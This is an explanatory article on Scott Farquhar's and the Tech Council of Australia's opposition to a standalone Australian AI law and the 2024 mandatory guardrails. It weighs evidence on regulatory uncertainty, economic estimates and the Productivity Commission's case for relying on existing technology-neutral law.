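# Scott Farquhar's opposition to a standalone AI law and mandatory guardrails in Australia

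## The mandatory guardrails that Ed Husic proposed in 2024

Scott Farquhar is an Australian technology entrepreneur who founded the software company Atlassian with a university classmate, Mike Cannon-Brookes, in the early 2000s and was its co-chief executive until 2024. He has been a director of the Tech Council of Australia, the industry body for technology firms operating in the country, since its founding. In late March 2025 he succeeded Robyn Denholm, the chair of Tesla, as the council's chair, as InnovationAus reported in *Scott Farquhar takes the chair at Tech Council of Australia*. The council has more than 170 member companies, according to IT Brief Australia's *Tech Council of Australia appoints new Chief Executive* (2026). Its annual meeting in February 2026 confirmed Farquhar as a director for three more years.

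Farquhar opposes a standalone AI act, meaning a single AI-specific law that covers the whole economy. He argues that Australia's existing laws are broadly fit for AI and that the prospect of new legislation deters investment. Much of the existing law is technology-neutral, so it applies to what people do regardless of the tools they use. In principle, a lender that rejects applicants because they are women breaks anti-discrimination law whether a clerk or a computer model made the decision.

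On 5 September 2024 Ed Husic, then the industry minister, released a consultation paper in which the Department of Industry, Science and Resources (*Safe and responsible AI in Australia*, 2024) proposed ten mandatory guardrails, or legal duties for those who develop or deploy high-risk AI. The department accepted that privacy, consumer, corporations and other laws already applied to AI. But it said that many of these laws put obligations on businesses that use an AI system and not on its developers, and that they deal mainly with harm that has already happened. The guardrails would require companies to take steps before a system reaches the public.

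The department also expected the guardrails to help investment. It argued that rules in line with those of other countries would reduce the burden on Australian exporters and attract foreign business. It gave no figure for this claim, which directly contradicts Farquhar's.

### What counted as high-risk AI

The department proposed two categories. One covered AI systems whose uses a company knows or can foresee. The company would judge those uses against a set of principles, looking for risks to:

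- a person's rights under Australian or international human rights law
- a person's physical or mental health or safety
- a person's legal position or reputation, or something similarly significant
- groups of people, including the collective rights of cultural groups
- the wider economy, society, environment and rule of law

It would then weigh how severe and how widespread the effects would be.

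A service that scans CVs and decides who is suitable for a job would count as high-risk, because it can shut people out of work and discriminate against certain groups. Software that pre-fills payroll forms from attendance records probably would not. Rostering software might count if, for example, it ignored an employee's caring duties. Facial recognition might also count, depending on its use, and would be more likely to if it decided who gets a government service than if it unlocked a personal phone.

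The European Union and Canada had preferred lists of high-risk uses, such as hiring and policing. A list is easier to apply, but the department worried that it would catch harmless uses within a risky field, and it asked respondents whether they wanted a list or principles. The choice matters to the argument about investment because principles leave each company to work out whether the law applies to it, and a company that is unsure cannot easily estimate the cost of complying.

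The other category was general-purpose AI, meaning models that people can use or adapt for many purposes, such as the GPT models behind ChatGPT. The department reasoned that nobody can foresee every use of such a model, and that by the time a particular risk becomes foreseeable, it may be too late to prevent it. The paper is inconsistent about how many models this would cover. It first confines the category to "advanced, highly-capable" models, then eleven pages later proposes to apply the guardrails to all general-purpose models. In a question to respondents, the department raised a third possibility, a threshold based on the amount of computation used to train a model (10^25 or 10^26 operations). The broad version would cover even a small model that a start-up releases for free, while the narrow one would cover perhaps a few dozen products from the largest laboratories.

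### The ten guardrails

The duties would have applied to developers, who design, build, train, adapt or combine AI models, and to deployers, who supply or use an AI system to provide a product or service, but not to end users. One company could be both developer and deployer, and the department left open how much a deployer could modify somebody else's model before it took on a developer's duties too. The department divided the duties according to how much control each party had, since a firm that buys in a model usually cannot see or change the training data.

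| Guardrail | What developers would do | What deployers would do |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1. Accountability | Publish governance policies, reporting lines and a compliance strategy | Publish the same, including who oversees the system in use |
| 2. Risk management | Identify and reduce risks, including flaws inherent in a general-purpose model | Follow the developer's instructions, manage risks specific to their use and watch for new ones |
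| 3. Data governance | Check the quality and origin of training and test data, and store it securely | Do the same for any data they add |
| 4. Testing and monitoring | Test against relevant measures before release and keep monitoring afterwards | Monitor the system in operation |
| 5. Human oversight | Build systems that people can understand and interrupt | Train the people who oversee the system |
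| 6. Informing users | Build in labelling of AI-generated content where feasible | Tell people when AI makes decisions about them or interacts with them, and try to label its output |
| 7. Contesting outcomes | (no duty) | Set up a complaints process for people whom the system harms |
| 8. Supply-chain transparency | Explain the model's abilities, limits and risks to deployers | Report incidents and new risks to developers |
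| 9. Records | Keep technical documents on design, data, training and testing | Keep records of deployment and use |
| 10. Conformity assessment | Assess compliance before deployment | Possibly reassess after retraining or other changes that affect compliance |

The guardrails would require companies to obtain training data legally and disclose where it came from. Developers of general-purpose models would have to attack their own models to look for dangerous abilities, which is known as adversarial testing. Any organisation that trained a large state-of-the-art model with potentially dangerous abilities would have to disclose the training run to the government. The department accepted that human oversight is not always possible in real time, and in those cases it asked for a design that lets somebody review and reverse the system's decision later.

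The proposal left open much of what would determine the cost. The department had not decided whether developers, outside firms or regulators would carry out the conformity assessments, which check that a system meets the guardrails. It conceded that record-keeping can be a major burden, especially for small and medium-sized businesses, and asked for ways to lighten it. The proposal did not yet include penalties. When a journalist brought up fines at the launch, Husic (*Press conference on AI guardrails policy*) left the matter to the consultation, though he wanted "some sort of enforceable framework".

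### The voluntary standard

On the same day, the government released the Voluntary AI Safety Standard. It is easy to confuse with the guardrails because it also has ten items, and the first nine are almost word for word the same. The Tech Council of Australia's *TCA Summary*, a briefing for the council's members, sets out both lists. The tenth guardrail is conformity assessment, which would require a company to certify that it had met the other nine. The standard's tenth item is engagement with stakeholders instead.

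The voluntary standard took effect immediately and applied to all kinds of organisations, whatever the level of risk. Its first version was aimed at organisations that deploy AI. Husic presented it as a way for companies to prepare for the binding rules. To show that they needed to, he cited a survey by the National AI Centre, which also wrote the standard. Around 80 per cent of businesses in the survey believed they were doing the right thing on AI, but less than a third followed best practice.

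### Three legal routes

The guardrails were a list of duties not yet written into law, and the department set out three options for legislating them.

Option 1 was to write the guardrails into existing laws, sector by sector. Companies and regulators already know those laws, and a firm that works in a single sector would avoid a second layer of rules. But the department expected definitions to diverge, some regulators to give AI low priority, and firms that work across several sectors to face a growing compliance load. It also noted that duties before release could apply only in fields whose laws already allow them, such as medicines and medical devices.

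Option 2 was framework legislation. One new statute would contain the definitions, the threshold for high risk and the guardrails, but it would bind nobody until other laws referred to it. Existing regulators would then enforce the guardrails with their existing penalties. This would keep the definitions consistent across laws, but it would not extend the law's reach, because each existing act would keep its own scope and powers.

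Option 3 was a standalone AI act that would bind companies directly and be enforced by an independent AI regulator, which could be an existing body with wider powers. The department modelled it more on a Canadian bill, the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act, than on the European Union's law. A sector's own law could take precedence where it already met the standard, and the act could exclude some fields, such as software in medical devices. The department acknowledged that the act might still duplicate existing obligations, and that finding or creating a regulator would take time and money.

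The department named no favourite, but its analysis leans towards Option 3, the only route that it credited with full coverage and consistent enforcement.

Which duties to impose is a separate question from which law to put them in. A person can accept all ten guardrails and still reject a standalone act, and several respondents to the consultation took roughly that position. But the guardrails on testing and training data fall mostly on developers, and many existing laws do not cover developers, if the department was right about the reach of those laws. Anyone who wants those duties without a new act would then need to say which other law would impose them.

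### The submissions of October 2024

The four-week consultation closed on 4 October 2024. It drew over 300 submissions, according to the Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Published responses*. Husic saw overwhelming support for action on high-risk AI but disagreement over what form it should take, Swan (2024) reported in *Time-Consuming and Costly* for *The Age*. Human rights organisations, media companies and many academic institutions wanted an AI act, while Atlassian and Australia's big four banks did not.

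The Australian Human Rights Commission (*Guardrails for High-risk AI*, 2024) and the consumer group CHOICE (*Introducing mandatory guardrails for AI in high-risk settings*, 2024) were among those calling for an act. The Australian Academy of Science's *Submission—AI guardrails in high-risk settings* (2024) recommended Option 3. *Safe and responsible AI in Australia*, by the academics Angus, Bailo and colleagues (2024), also backed an act, but as one step rather than a complete answer. The most direct argument in Swan's report came from the union for journalists and performers, which said that only an economy-wide act would achieve what the government had set out to do.

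Opponents of an act objected to different things. The Financial Services Council, which speaks for the investment industry, favoured risk-based rules and chose Option 2. The Menzies Research Centre, a think tank linked to the Liberal Party, rejected the preventive approach itself. Its *MRC Submission* (2024) likened that approach to banning fast cars because drivers might speed. Some in the technology industry wanted quick regulation. The Australian Information Industry Association, which had taken part in the expert group behind the proposal, issued a statement on the day of the launch urging the government to adopt the guardrails before the next election (AIIA, 2024).

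In its first response, a September briefing, the Tech Council of Australia supported the release of both the voluntary standard and the proposals paper, and favoured options that used the expertise of established regulators. It had questions about thresholds, enforcement and whether companies would assess their own risk. By October it opposed both an overarching AI act and a single AI regulator, according to its submission as quoted by Swan. The council argued that a new regulator would be "time-consuming and costly" and would concentrate expertise in one place when agencies across government needed to build it.

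The objection about cost is weaker than it looks, because Option 3 allowed for the use of an existing regulator. The point about expertise is stronger, and it resembles the department's concern that Option 1 would produce different rules in every sector. In the passages that Swan quotes, the council argues about how government should organise itself and does not mention investment.

The council's statements and Swan's report do not show which of the other two options the council preferred, because leaving enforcement with established regulators fits Option 1 and Option 2 equally well. There is even less evidence of Atlassian's preference, since Swan reports only that the company did not favour an act.

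Some doubts came from regulators, who would have had to work alongside any new body. In *Introducing mandatory guardrails for AI in high-risk settings* (2024), the corporate regulator, ASIC, thought Options 1 and 2 would divide responsibilities more clearly and with less overlap. It granted that Option 3 might be the more efficient way to regulate the AI supply chain, where the developers are. The Digital Platform Regulators Forum (2024) brings together the competition, communications, online safety and privacy regulators. In a joint submission, it rejected the need for specific new AI laws because they would cut across the boundaries between agencies, as Cropp and Panichi (2024) reported in *Australian regulators, corporates warn against adoption of standalone AI law*.

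That probably overstates the forum's doubts about the guardrails. One of its members, the privacy regulator (OAIC), broadly supported them in its *DISR proposals paper for introducing mandatory guardrails for AI in high-risk settings* and preferred framework legislation, which would itself be a new law. Agencies also have an obvious interest in keeping their existing responsibilities. Still, their doubts show that resistance to an act was not limited to the companies that would have had to comply with it.

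All of this happened before Farquhar became chair. In October 2024 Denholm was chair, and Farquhar was a director who had already given up his executive role at Atlassian. The Tech Council of Australia had opposed a single AI regulator in an earlier consultation, as InnovationAus reported in *Tech Council balks at EU-style AI Act*. In October 2023 it told a New South Wales parliamentary inquiry that governments should support existing regulators and reform the law where there were "genuine gaps". The council's position already resembled the one Farquhar would argue for in 2025, but the 2024 statements came from the council and Atlassian, not from him. Husic left the portfolio in May 2025, weeks after Farquhar became chair, and that December the government dropped the plan for a standalone act.

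## What Farquhar argues, and the evidence on investment

Farquhar set out his views in an address to the National Press Club in Canberra on 30 July 2025, three weeks before a government roundtable on productivity. He spent most of it on data centres and on how businesses and government agencies could use AI. Near the end, he included regulation in a short list of "basics" that Australia still had to fix, alongside skilled migration and stock options for start-up employees. He called current regulations "broadly fit for the AI age" and said that uncertainty about future legislation was already deterring international investment (Farquhar, 2025, *Tech Council boss Scott Farquhar on Australia’s AI future and techno optimism*).

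He seems to have said little more on the subject in public. In the address he gave no example of a harm that existing law covers, named no investor who had stayed away and did not mention an AI act. He said a Tech Council white paper would follow with more recommendations. Press accounts by Rintoul (*Atlassian co-founder Scott Farquhar urges Australia to embrace AI*) and Tan (*Embrace AI or suffer*) report his remarks on job cuts, China and business research, but nothing further on AI legislation.

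At the Tech Council's National Tech Summit that September, he called for less red tape and more capital for Australian AI companies, as Sinha (2025) reported in *Innovate, don't just import AI, tech industry group chief tells Australia*. According to Capital Brief, he had also read 104 national AI plans at a time when Australia had none. When he spoke at the Australian Financial Review's AI summit in June 2026, the remarks that drew attention were about copyright. He does not appear to have commented publicly on the binding standards the government announced the following month.

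Taken with the rest of the address, his sentence on regulation fits into an argument with four steps:

1. Existing laws already reach most of the harm that AI can do.
2. The prospect of a new law makes Australia a riskier place to invest.
3. Countries that adopt a technology early gain lasting advantages, so investment lost now is hard to win back.
4. The government should therefore not add an AI act.

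Farquhar did not say outright that Australia doesn't need an AI act, but Damian Kassabgi, then the council's chief executive, did. "We don't need an AI act," he said in August 2025, as Dudley-Nicholson reported in *Why Australian AI regulation could be a legal patchwork*. Kassabgi wanted an AI strategy and plan instead. He argued that privacy intrusion, copyright breaches and defamation were already illegal, and that training regulators and departments in how current laws apply to AI would be more productive.

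This view has some support outside the industry. Geoff Webb of Monash University told Dudley-Nicholson that if an AI system should not do something, no system should. He thought a law written only for AI would invite lawyers to argue that a product was not AI. But he also thought the government could strengthen privacy, copyright and data laws, which is more than Kassabgi asked for.

When the ABC's 7.30 program asked Farquhar in August 2025 whether anything about AI scared him, he mentioned "crazy, out there scenarios" and put their chances very low, according to Startup Daily's *Tech Council boss Scott Farquhar says it’s cool to lift Atlassian’s IP* (2025). This judgement matters because the department had proposed guardrails for general-purpose models partly to deal with dangers nobody could foresee. Someone who thinks such dangers are more likely could want those guardrails even if existing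 law handles everyday harms well.

Farquhar supported his claim about early adopters with the examples of England, where coal led to railways, steel and a navy, and Singapore, which opened a container port in the 1970s ahead of most of its regional rivals. Two successes cannot show how often an early start succeeds. They also have little to do with regulation, since Singapore got ahead by building a port. Farquhar said that in 2014 he had wanted government to leave software companies alone, but that AI required a partnership with government.

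### Uncertainty and investment

Economists have a standard explanation of why the prospect of a law might hold back investment. Suppose a company can build an AI system that would earn it $3 million under present law but lose it $1 million under a strict new law, with each outcome equally likely. If it builds now, it earns $1 million on average. If it waits for parliament to decide, and builds only if the strict law fails, it earns $1.5 million on average, minus the cost of the delay. So a company may put off even a project it expects to be profitable. A mild law would not have this effect, because the company would make money either way and would have no reason to wait.

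If a company is delaying an AI project because it doesn't know what the law will be, any decision by parliament ends the wait. A strict law could still end the project, but because of the cost of complying. Farquhar's complaint about uncertainty is therefore a reason for the government to decide quickly, but not a reason to decide against a law. A 2025 opinion piece in Australian Outlook used the same reasoning to argue for rules, saying that predictable, technology-neutral, risk-based rules would lower the "policy risk premium" that stops boards from approving AI projects.

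The best evidence on this step comes from Brennan, Gibbons and colleagues (2025), in *AI, Productivity, and Australia’s Choice of Regulatory Framework*, a joint paper by the economic research institute e61 and the Human Technology Institute at the University of Technology Sydney. They point out that companies cannot easily undo their spending on AI, much of which is for retraining staff and reorganising work. In Australia, past rises in economic uncertainty have coincided with materially slower growth in employment and business investment. Uncertainty about policy has also been associated with lower investment, especially in the sectors most exposed to policy.

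They also cite some evidence that helps Farquhar in particular, because it suggests that a rise in uncertainty does more harm than an equal fall does good. A government that raises the prospect of a severe law may therefore do damage that later reassurance does not repair. But all of these findings concern uncertainty in general. Brennan and colleagues infer that AI investment is also sensitive to it, but do not estimate how much investment Australia has lost to talk of an AI act.

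They also doubt that leaving AI alone would create certainty. The states might pass their own laws (New South Wales and Victoria were already reforming their workplace surveillance laws), and a serious harm could push a government into hasty legislation. They also have doubts about detailed AI-specific law on the European model. Such law is clear at first, but it can become outdated quickly and burden small firms most. They prefer technology-neutral law, with AI-specific rules only where there is a strong case for them. That is close to Farquhar's position, but they say this approach works only if regulators have enough resources, give guidance early and interpret the law consistently.

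In *Australia's Generative AI opportunity* (2023), a report produced with Microsoft, the Tech Council of Australia listed regulatory uncertainty among the barriers to AI and said that the timing of regulatory guidance made investment decisions difficult, but it did not quantify the effect. It also counted stable regulatory settings among Australia's advantages and said that the government's habit of consulting on new rules promoted certainty.

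Farquhar's own account of data centres also weakens the claim. He said that companies choosing a site consider building costs, power and water, the country's laws, skilled workers and access to chips, and that Australia scored well on all of these. He then named three barriers to further growth: copyright law, a shortage of tradespeople and other countries' wish to keep their data under their own laws. He did not include uncertainty about AI legislation.

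The guardrails would probably have had little direct effect on data centre owners, because they targeted AI developers and deployers. A company that trained a model in an Australian data centre might have had to comply, but training elsewhere would not have exempted it if the rules also covered models trained overseas and sold in Australia. The argument is more plausible for companies that build or use AI in fields such as hiring, where the guardrails would have applied directly.

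Toby Walsh, chief scientist of the AI Institute at the University of New South Wales, agrees that uncertainty is holding back investment, but he blames the government's delay. By August 2025 Australia had been through a Senate inquiry, two public consultations and an expert group that no longer existed. After the roundtable, Treasurer Jim Chalmers promised a gap analysis to establish whether existing laws were enough or whether Australia needed "one overarching bill". Walsh told Dudley-Nicholson that quite a few people in the industry were holding off because of the government's "dithering", for fear of finding they had crossed a line. He wanted protections like Europe's, but mainly he wanted the government to decide whether to enforce existing laws more vigorously or pass a new one. In 2026 he criticised the government for dropping its plans for dedicated AI laws, Information Age reported.

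Walsh's evidence is second-hand and Farquhar gave none. Still, both men report the same problem even though they want different things from government, so the problem is more likely to be real. Farquhar could answer that ruling out an act ends the uncertainty at once, whereas passing one might take years, especially as the 2024 proposal left so much open. But a government can reverse a decision not to legislate, and this one announced binding standards seven months after it dropped the act.

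### The $115 billion estimate

In his address, Farquhar said AI could add up to $115 billion a year to the Australian economy by 2030 if businesses simply adopted existing tools. The figure comes from the highest of three scenarios in the Tech Council's 2023 report.

| Scenario | Share of suitable working hours in which AI is in use by 2030 | Value added in 2030 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Slow adoption | 13% | $45 billion |
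| Medium adoption | 21% | $75 billion |
| Fast adoption | 33% | $115 billion |

To reach these numbers, the council first reviewed a database of the tasks in each occupation and judged that generative AI could automate 22 per cent of an average worker's hours and assist with another 22 per cent. To estimate how much of this potential businesses would use by 2030, it fitted an S-shaped curve to the spread of the internet in Australia and assumed that AI would spread the same way. In the fast scenario, AI in 2023 was at the point on the curve that the internet had reached in 1993. In the slow scenario, it was at the point the internet had reached in 1987.

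The council valued the automated hours by the extra output workers could produce in the time saved, excluding time they would not put to other use. It valued the assisted hours at a 20 per cent wage premium, to reflect better work. It then added Australia's likely share of the world market for AI software. About 70 per cent of the total came from higher productivity.

This calculation compares scenarios that differ in how fast businesses adopt AI, and it does not account for regulation. Each percentage point of adoption is worth roughly $3.5 billion a year. Estimating the cost of an AI act would require knowing how many percentage points it would take off adoption, and neither Farquhar nor the council has given a number. Microsoft said in *Generative AI could contribute $115 billion annually to Australia’s economy by 2030*, its announcement of the report, that the gain depended on the pace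 of adoption and on support for workers who had to change tasks.

Elsewhere in the report, the Tech Council of Australia said that Australia would get the benefits in any scenario only if it managed AI responsibly, and that industry and government needed to "establish regulations" to promote transparency and accountability. It asked the government to look for gaps in existing law and find out whether generative AI needed its own rules. It also cited research in which only a third of Australians trusted AI, and argued that more trust would encourage adoption.

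A survey of more than 2,000 people for the Minderoo Foundation, a philanthropic organisation, gives this some support. In August 2025, 68 per cent said they would be more likely to trust AI if clear laws governed it, and 59 per cent wanted rules for AI even if the rules limited its benefits. If trust leads people to use AI, a law could speed up adoption. But the answers do not show that these people would use AI more. "Clear laws" could also mean existing laws that regulators explain and enforce, which is what Kassabgi wanted.

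The estimate could be too high or too low. OpenAI gave the same $115 billion figure in its policy proposals, which Uri Gal, a professor of business information systems, criticised in the University of Sydney's *Could AI really boost Australia's economy by $115 billion a year?* (2025). Gal thought the gains would arrive much more slowly. He noted that about 40 per cent of American adults used generative AI, but that it accounted for less than 5 per cent of working hours and had raised labour productivity by less than 1 per cent. But the estimate could be too low because the council assumed that AI would be about as capable in 2030 as it was in 2023, which has already proved far too cautious. In October 2025, IT Brief Australia reported a later estimate of up to $142 billion a year, of which $112 billion again came from faster adoption.

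### Copyright and the European law

Farquhar calls current rules broadly fit, yet he has repeatedly asked for new legislation on copyright. In the Press Club address he urged the attorney-general to amend the Copyright Act and look at exceptions that would let developers train models on other people's work without permission, which he said could unlock billions of dollars in foreign investment. Two weeks later, The Guardian reported, he told 7.30 that AI data mining was "probably illegal under Australian law" and that this hurt investment. By June 2026 he was warning that data centres "will go elsewhere", according to The Music's *ARIA, APRA AMCOS Heads Respond To Calls For Pro-AI Copyright Overhaul*. Annabelle Herd, head of the recording industry association ARIA, replied that four licensing deals would cover around 80 per cent of the world's recordings. Chalmers had already said, in an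 August 2025 interview published by Treasury (2025), that growth in data centres did not necessarily rely on the change Farquhar wanted. Farquhar's best defence is that "broadly" leaves room for exceptions, and that he consistently wants the law to restrict AI less. But on copyright he blames an existing law for deterring investment, and a long fight over changing it would also create uncertainty.

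Atlassian's view of Europe's AI law is harder to reconcile with opposition to an AI act. Shortly before the European Union enacted its AI Act in 2024, while Farquhar was still co-chief executive, Atlassian welcomed the law and its "regulatory guardrails" and said that thoughtful regulation could build trust. It approved of the Act's fairly narrow set of prohibited and high-risk uses, which would leave most systems under lighter rules, and praised its codes of conduct and conformity assessments. A few months later, the company opposed a standalone act in Australia.

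The statement was the company's, and Farquhar may not have shared every part of it. One could also reasonably hold both positions. The European law was about to take effect whatever Atlassian thought, so companies could plan for it, whereas the Australian proposal was unfinished and, in its broad version, would have covered every general-purpose model. A second law with different definitions would also have added to compliance costs. Still, Atlassian's welcome makes it hard to argue that a standalone AI act deters investment whatever it contains. The welcome may overstate how much the company liked the European law, because about 120,000 of its more than 300,000 customers were in Europe, the Middle East and Africa, which gave it good reason not to criticise the law.

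## Whether existing laws cover the harms AI causes

Farquhar did not develop his legal premise. The fullest written version of it is *Harnessing data and digital technology*, the final report of an inquiry that Chalmers had ordered from the Productivity Commission, the government's independent adviser on economic and social policy. The commission published an interim report in August 2025, soon after Farquhar's address, and completed the final one that December.

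### The Productivity Commission's order of steps

The commission thought existing rules already covered many of the harms, but it did not assume that they covered all of them. It proposed a procedure for finding out:

1. Work out how people use AI in a particular field and how much risk this adds.
2. Check whether existing law covers the added risk, if necessary with clearer guidance or better enforcement.
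3. If it does not, amend the law or pass a new technology-neutral one.
4. Write rules for AI alone only as a last resort.

Agencies that already know a field would carry out these reviews, called gap analyses. The commission's model was a review by the Therapeutic Goods Administration, which regulates medicines and medical devices. The agency found its legislation largely appropriate for AI, although terms such as "manufacturer" might need new definitions. Treasury found the same problem with "manufacturer" in consumer law.

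These results support Farquhar's phrase "broadly fit", but only in fields that somebody has reviewed. The commission wanted the missing reviews to begin immediately, which suggests it did not already know what they would find. It agreed with Farquhar that an AI act should not come first, but was less sure than he was that existing law is good enough.

The Productivity Commission's interim report also recommended that the government pause the mandatory guardrails until the reviews were finished. The government had abandoned the guardrails by December, so the final report has no separate recommendation for a pause. It names the guardrails and the European Union's AI Act as examples of last-resort regulation.

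The interim report allowed AI-specific rules only where technology-neutral law was not feasible. In a smaller change, the final report also allows them where such law is feasible but cannot reduce the risk enough.

The commission thought the guardrails worked well as voluntary guidance, but it had three objections to making them compulsory. The guardrails took no account of existing laws and would duplicate their requirements in fields such as medical devices. They could classify everyday tools such as ChatGPT as high-risk. They also regulated a company's processes, so they would not directly prevent harm.

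The Law Council of Australia accepted most of this reasoning but not the pause. In *Harnessing data and digital technology*, its submission on the interim report, it supported the gap analyses and opposed a comprehensive AI act, but wanted work on the guardrails to continue because the technology was moving so fast. The commission replied that nobody could design guardrails to fit around existing law before finding out where the gaps were. That is a good reason to do the reviews quickly but a weaker one to stop drafting in the meantime, since the government could have revised a draft as the results came in.

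The final report also contains some of the evidence on investment that Farquhar left out. The accounting software company MYOB wanted clarity about the guardrails' timing and scope, and the health company Montu said uncertainty had made companies hesitant to adopt AI. The commission cited studies of the European Union's privacy law, the General Data Protection Regulation. One found that investment in technology ventures fell by 24 per cent relative to the United States, and another found that the number of new apps halved. But the regulation covers personal data across the whole economy, and most of the studies measured only short-term effects. They show that a broad, demanding law can deter investment, but they don't show that a law confined to high-risk AI would deter it as much.

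The commission disagreed with Farquhar on copyright. It quoted his complaint and accepted that Australian law made training AI models locally less attractive, but it called reform premature and recommended three years of monitoring.

### The $116 billion estimate

The commission estimated that AI would add $116 billion to Australia's gross domestic product over the next decade. It started from a calculation by the economist Daron Acemoglu, who multiplied the share of economic activity that AI would affect by the productivity gain in that activity. The commission thought two of his assumptions were too pessimistic.

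| Assumption or result | Acemoglu (United States) | Productivity Commission (Australia) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Share of tasks that AI could affect | 20% | 20% |
| Share of those tasks where using AI would pay | 23% | 70% |
| Share of economic activity affected | 4.6% | 14% |
| Productivity gain in that activity | 11.5% | 16.4% |
| Gain across the economy over ten years | 0.53% | 2.3% |

The 70 per cent is an average. The commission assumed that AI would be cost-effective in 50 per cent of cases where a company builds its own system and 90 per cent of cases where it buys one off the shelf. It also raised its estimate of the productivity gain because AI can save capital as well as labour. If eight programmers can do the work of ten, for example, the company also needs fewer laptops and less office space.

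The 2.3 per cent is a gain in multifactor productivity, meaning output from a given amount of labour and capital. Dividing it by labour's share of income (53 per cent) gives a rise in GDP of about 4.3 per cent. GDP was $2.67 trillion in 2023–24, so the rise is worth $116 billion, or about $4,400 per person.

The arithmetic shows that the $116 billion is a yearly amount, although "over the next decade" makes it sound like a ten-year total. After ten years of AI adoption, annual GDP would be $116 billion higher than without AI. The figure is close to the Tech Council's $115 billion only by coincidence, since that estimate used a different method and describes a gain that would arrive by 2030. The commission's estimate is probably too low, because most of its evidence on individual tasks came from older AI models.

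Like the Tech Council's figure, this one does not account for regulation, and the commission said it could not directly estimate the effect of AI policy.

### The argument for technology neutrality

The commission preferred technology-neutral law for much the same reason as Geoff Webb, who wanted the same rules for every system. Webb accepted that AI makes new things possible, but he told Dudley-Nicholson that parliament should pass laws on them that cover "any system doing them".

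If parliament banned AI systems from marking down women's CVs, the ban would not cover an employer who got the same result with a spreadsheet that deducts points for career breaks. The commission added that rules for one technology go out of date and discourage companies from using it, even where older methods do just as much harm.

The best example of the commission's approach is a 2024 law that made it a crime to share sexual images of people without their consent, whether the images are real or fake. Toby Walsh cited the law's ban on sharing deepfake nudes to argue the opposite, telling the National Press Club in February 2026 that "fresh harms" would need "fresh laws", Information Age reported. The law was new, as Walsh says, but it applies whether or not anyone used AI, so it fits the commission's approach too.

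Webb's principle works better for harmful results than for precautions. Parliament can forbid discrimination by any method, but how to prevent it depends on the method. An employer can train a recruiter but has to test software. The commission conceded that neutral law is not always enough. Imported cars, for example, must meet design rules before anyone can drive them on Australian roads.

### An example: a hiring tool that rejects qualified women

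The Department of Industry, Science and Resources noted in its 2024 proposal that Amazon had abandoned a hiring program that favoured men. The following example is invented.

A large employer buys an AI tool to score CVs. The developer trained it on the records of past employees, mostly men, and it has learned to mark down CVs with career breaks. Five hundred qualified men and five hundred qualified women apply. The tool passes 200 of the men but only 100 of the women to a recruiter. One of the other 400 women receives a standard rejection email.

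At least two federal laws could help her. The Sex Discrimination Act prohibits hiring practices that disadvantage women, even unintentionally, unless they are reasonable in the circumstances. She would have to show that the scoring disadvantaged women, and the employer would then have to prove that it was reasonable. The Fair Work Act prohibits an employer from refusing to hire someone because of their sex. In a claim under that act, the court presumes that the employer acted for the reason she alleges unless the employer proves otherwise. But the employer could argue that it had no such reason, because it did not know what the tool was doing.

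So the law covers this harm and puts part of the burden of proof on the employer. But she doesn't know about the 200 men and 100 women, and the employer might not have compared the numbers either. *Algorithmic Bias and Accountability*, an article on American law, describes how hiring software can find substitutes for traits such as poor health or likely pregnancy that the employer cannot detect.

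If she does suspect discrimination, she can complain to the Australian Human Rights Commission, which tries to help the two sides settle. If that fails, she can seek compensation in court. By then somebody else will probably have the job, and most of the other 399 women may never learn that they had a claim.

Some existing laws aim to prevent harm as well as compensate for it. Since 2022, the Sex Discrimination Act has required employers to take reasonable steps to eliminate sex discrimination at work as far as possible. But this duty does not specify how to test hiring software, and it falls on the employer rather than the company that built the software.

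The 2024 guardrails would have applied earlier and imposed more detailed duties. The developer would have had to test the tool before release, and comparing men's and women's results would have exposed the problem. The employer would have had to monitor the tool, keep records, tell applicants that AI was assessing them and give them a way to contest the result.

A law that offers a remedy after harm costs a company little unless somebody brings a claim, and it works well when victims know what happened and can prove it. Requiring companies to act before any harm occurs imposes costs on every company that uses such a tool, including those whose tools are fair, but it also protects people who would never have found out that they had been wronged. The guardrails would also have made the existing remedies easier to use, since the woman would have known that AI had scored her and the records would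 have given her evidence. They would still have depended on anti-discrimination law, because they did not define how large a gap between men and women was unlawful.

Parliament could require employers to test all automated hiring systems, whether or not they use AI, without passing an AI act. But that would still be new legislation of the kind Farquhar says deters investment.

### The critics' objections

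As the example shows, a victim of an opaque AI system may not know she has a claim. A court may also be unable to tell who caused the harm. In *Australia's official plan for AI safety*, Bello y Villarino and Fraser (2026) argue that AI systems are so complex and hard to explain that liability is difficult to assign under existing law. They also point out that Australian courts have decided almost no AI test cases in areas such as negligence and discrimination.

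The Productivity Commission conceded that the "black box" nature of AI might make causation harder to prove and leave it unclear whether the developer, the employer or somebody else was responsible. It replied that the answer varies from one law to another, so a single set of guardrails would be unnecessary in some cases and insufficient in others. It also warned that a new act would create uncertainty until courts had interpreted it. But if there are almost no test cases, companies face much the same uncertainty under existing laws.

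Other critics object to weak enforcement. *Australia’s national plan says existing laws are enough to regulate AI* (Russ-Smith, Motsi-Omoijiade and Lazarus, December 2025) criticises a system in which individuals have to win cases against well-resourced companies. According to UNSW's *‘Dangerously unprepared’* (2026), Walsh gave a similar example in his 2026 address, saying that about 10 per cent of Meta's 2024 revenue came from advertisements for scams and banned goods.

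But fraud is already illegal, so examples like this support stricter enforcement more than they support an AI act. Edward Santow, Nicholas Davis and Sophie Farthing, three researchers at the University of Technology Sydney, argued in 2023 that much of the problem was inconsistent enforcement of current law, though they also wanted reform and an independent AI commissioner. *Regulating AI the right way* (2025), by the commission's Stephen King and Julie Abramson, called on the government to strengthen rules where AI exposed gaps and to provide the resources to enforce them. The argument for relying on existing law fails if the government doesn't fund enforcement, which an AI act would also need.

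Walsh also asked why Australia should expect AI's benefits without the new laws other nations were passing. But by the commission's count, places with no AI-specific legislation in force produced 49 per cent of the GDP of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, while those with broad laws like Europe's produced 35 per cent. Australia was therefore not unusual in lacking an AI-specific law in December 2025, but this does not show that its existing laws were adequate.

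Some risks fall under several regulators. An article from the Lowy Institute, a foreign policy think tank, called reliance on older laws a "structural gamble" because the government had not explained how it would manage risks that span privacy, competition, employment and national security. The commission wanted each agency to review its own field, which keeps decisions with people who know it, in coordination with the government's new AI Safety Institute, which would monitor and test AI. But as Russ-Smith and colleagues point out, the AI Safety Institute can only advise, so it cannot make an agency act on a risk that every agency considers another's responsibility.

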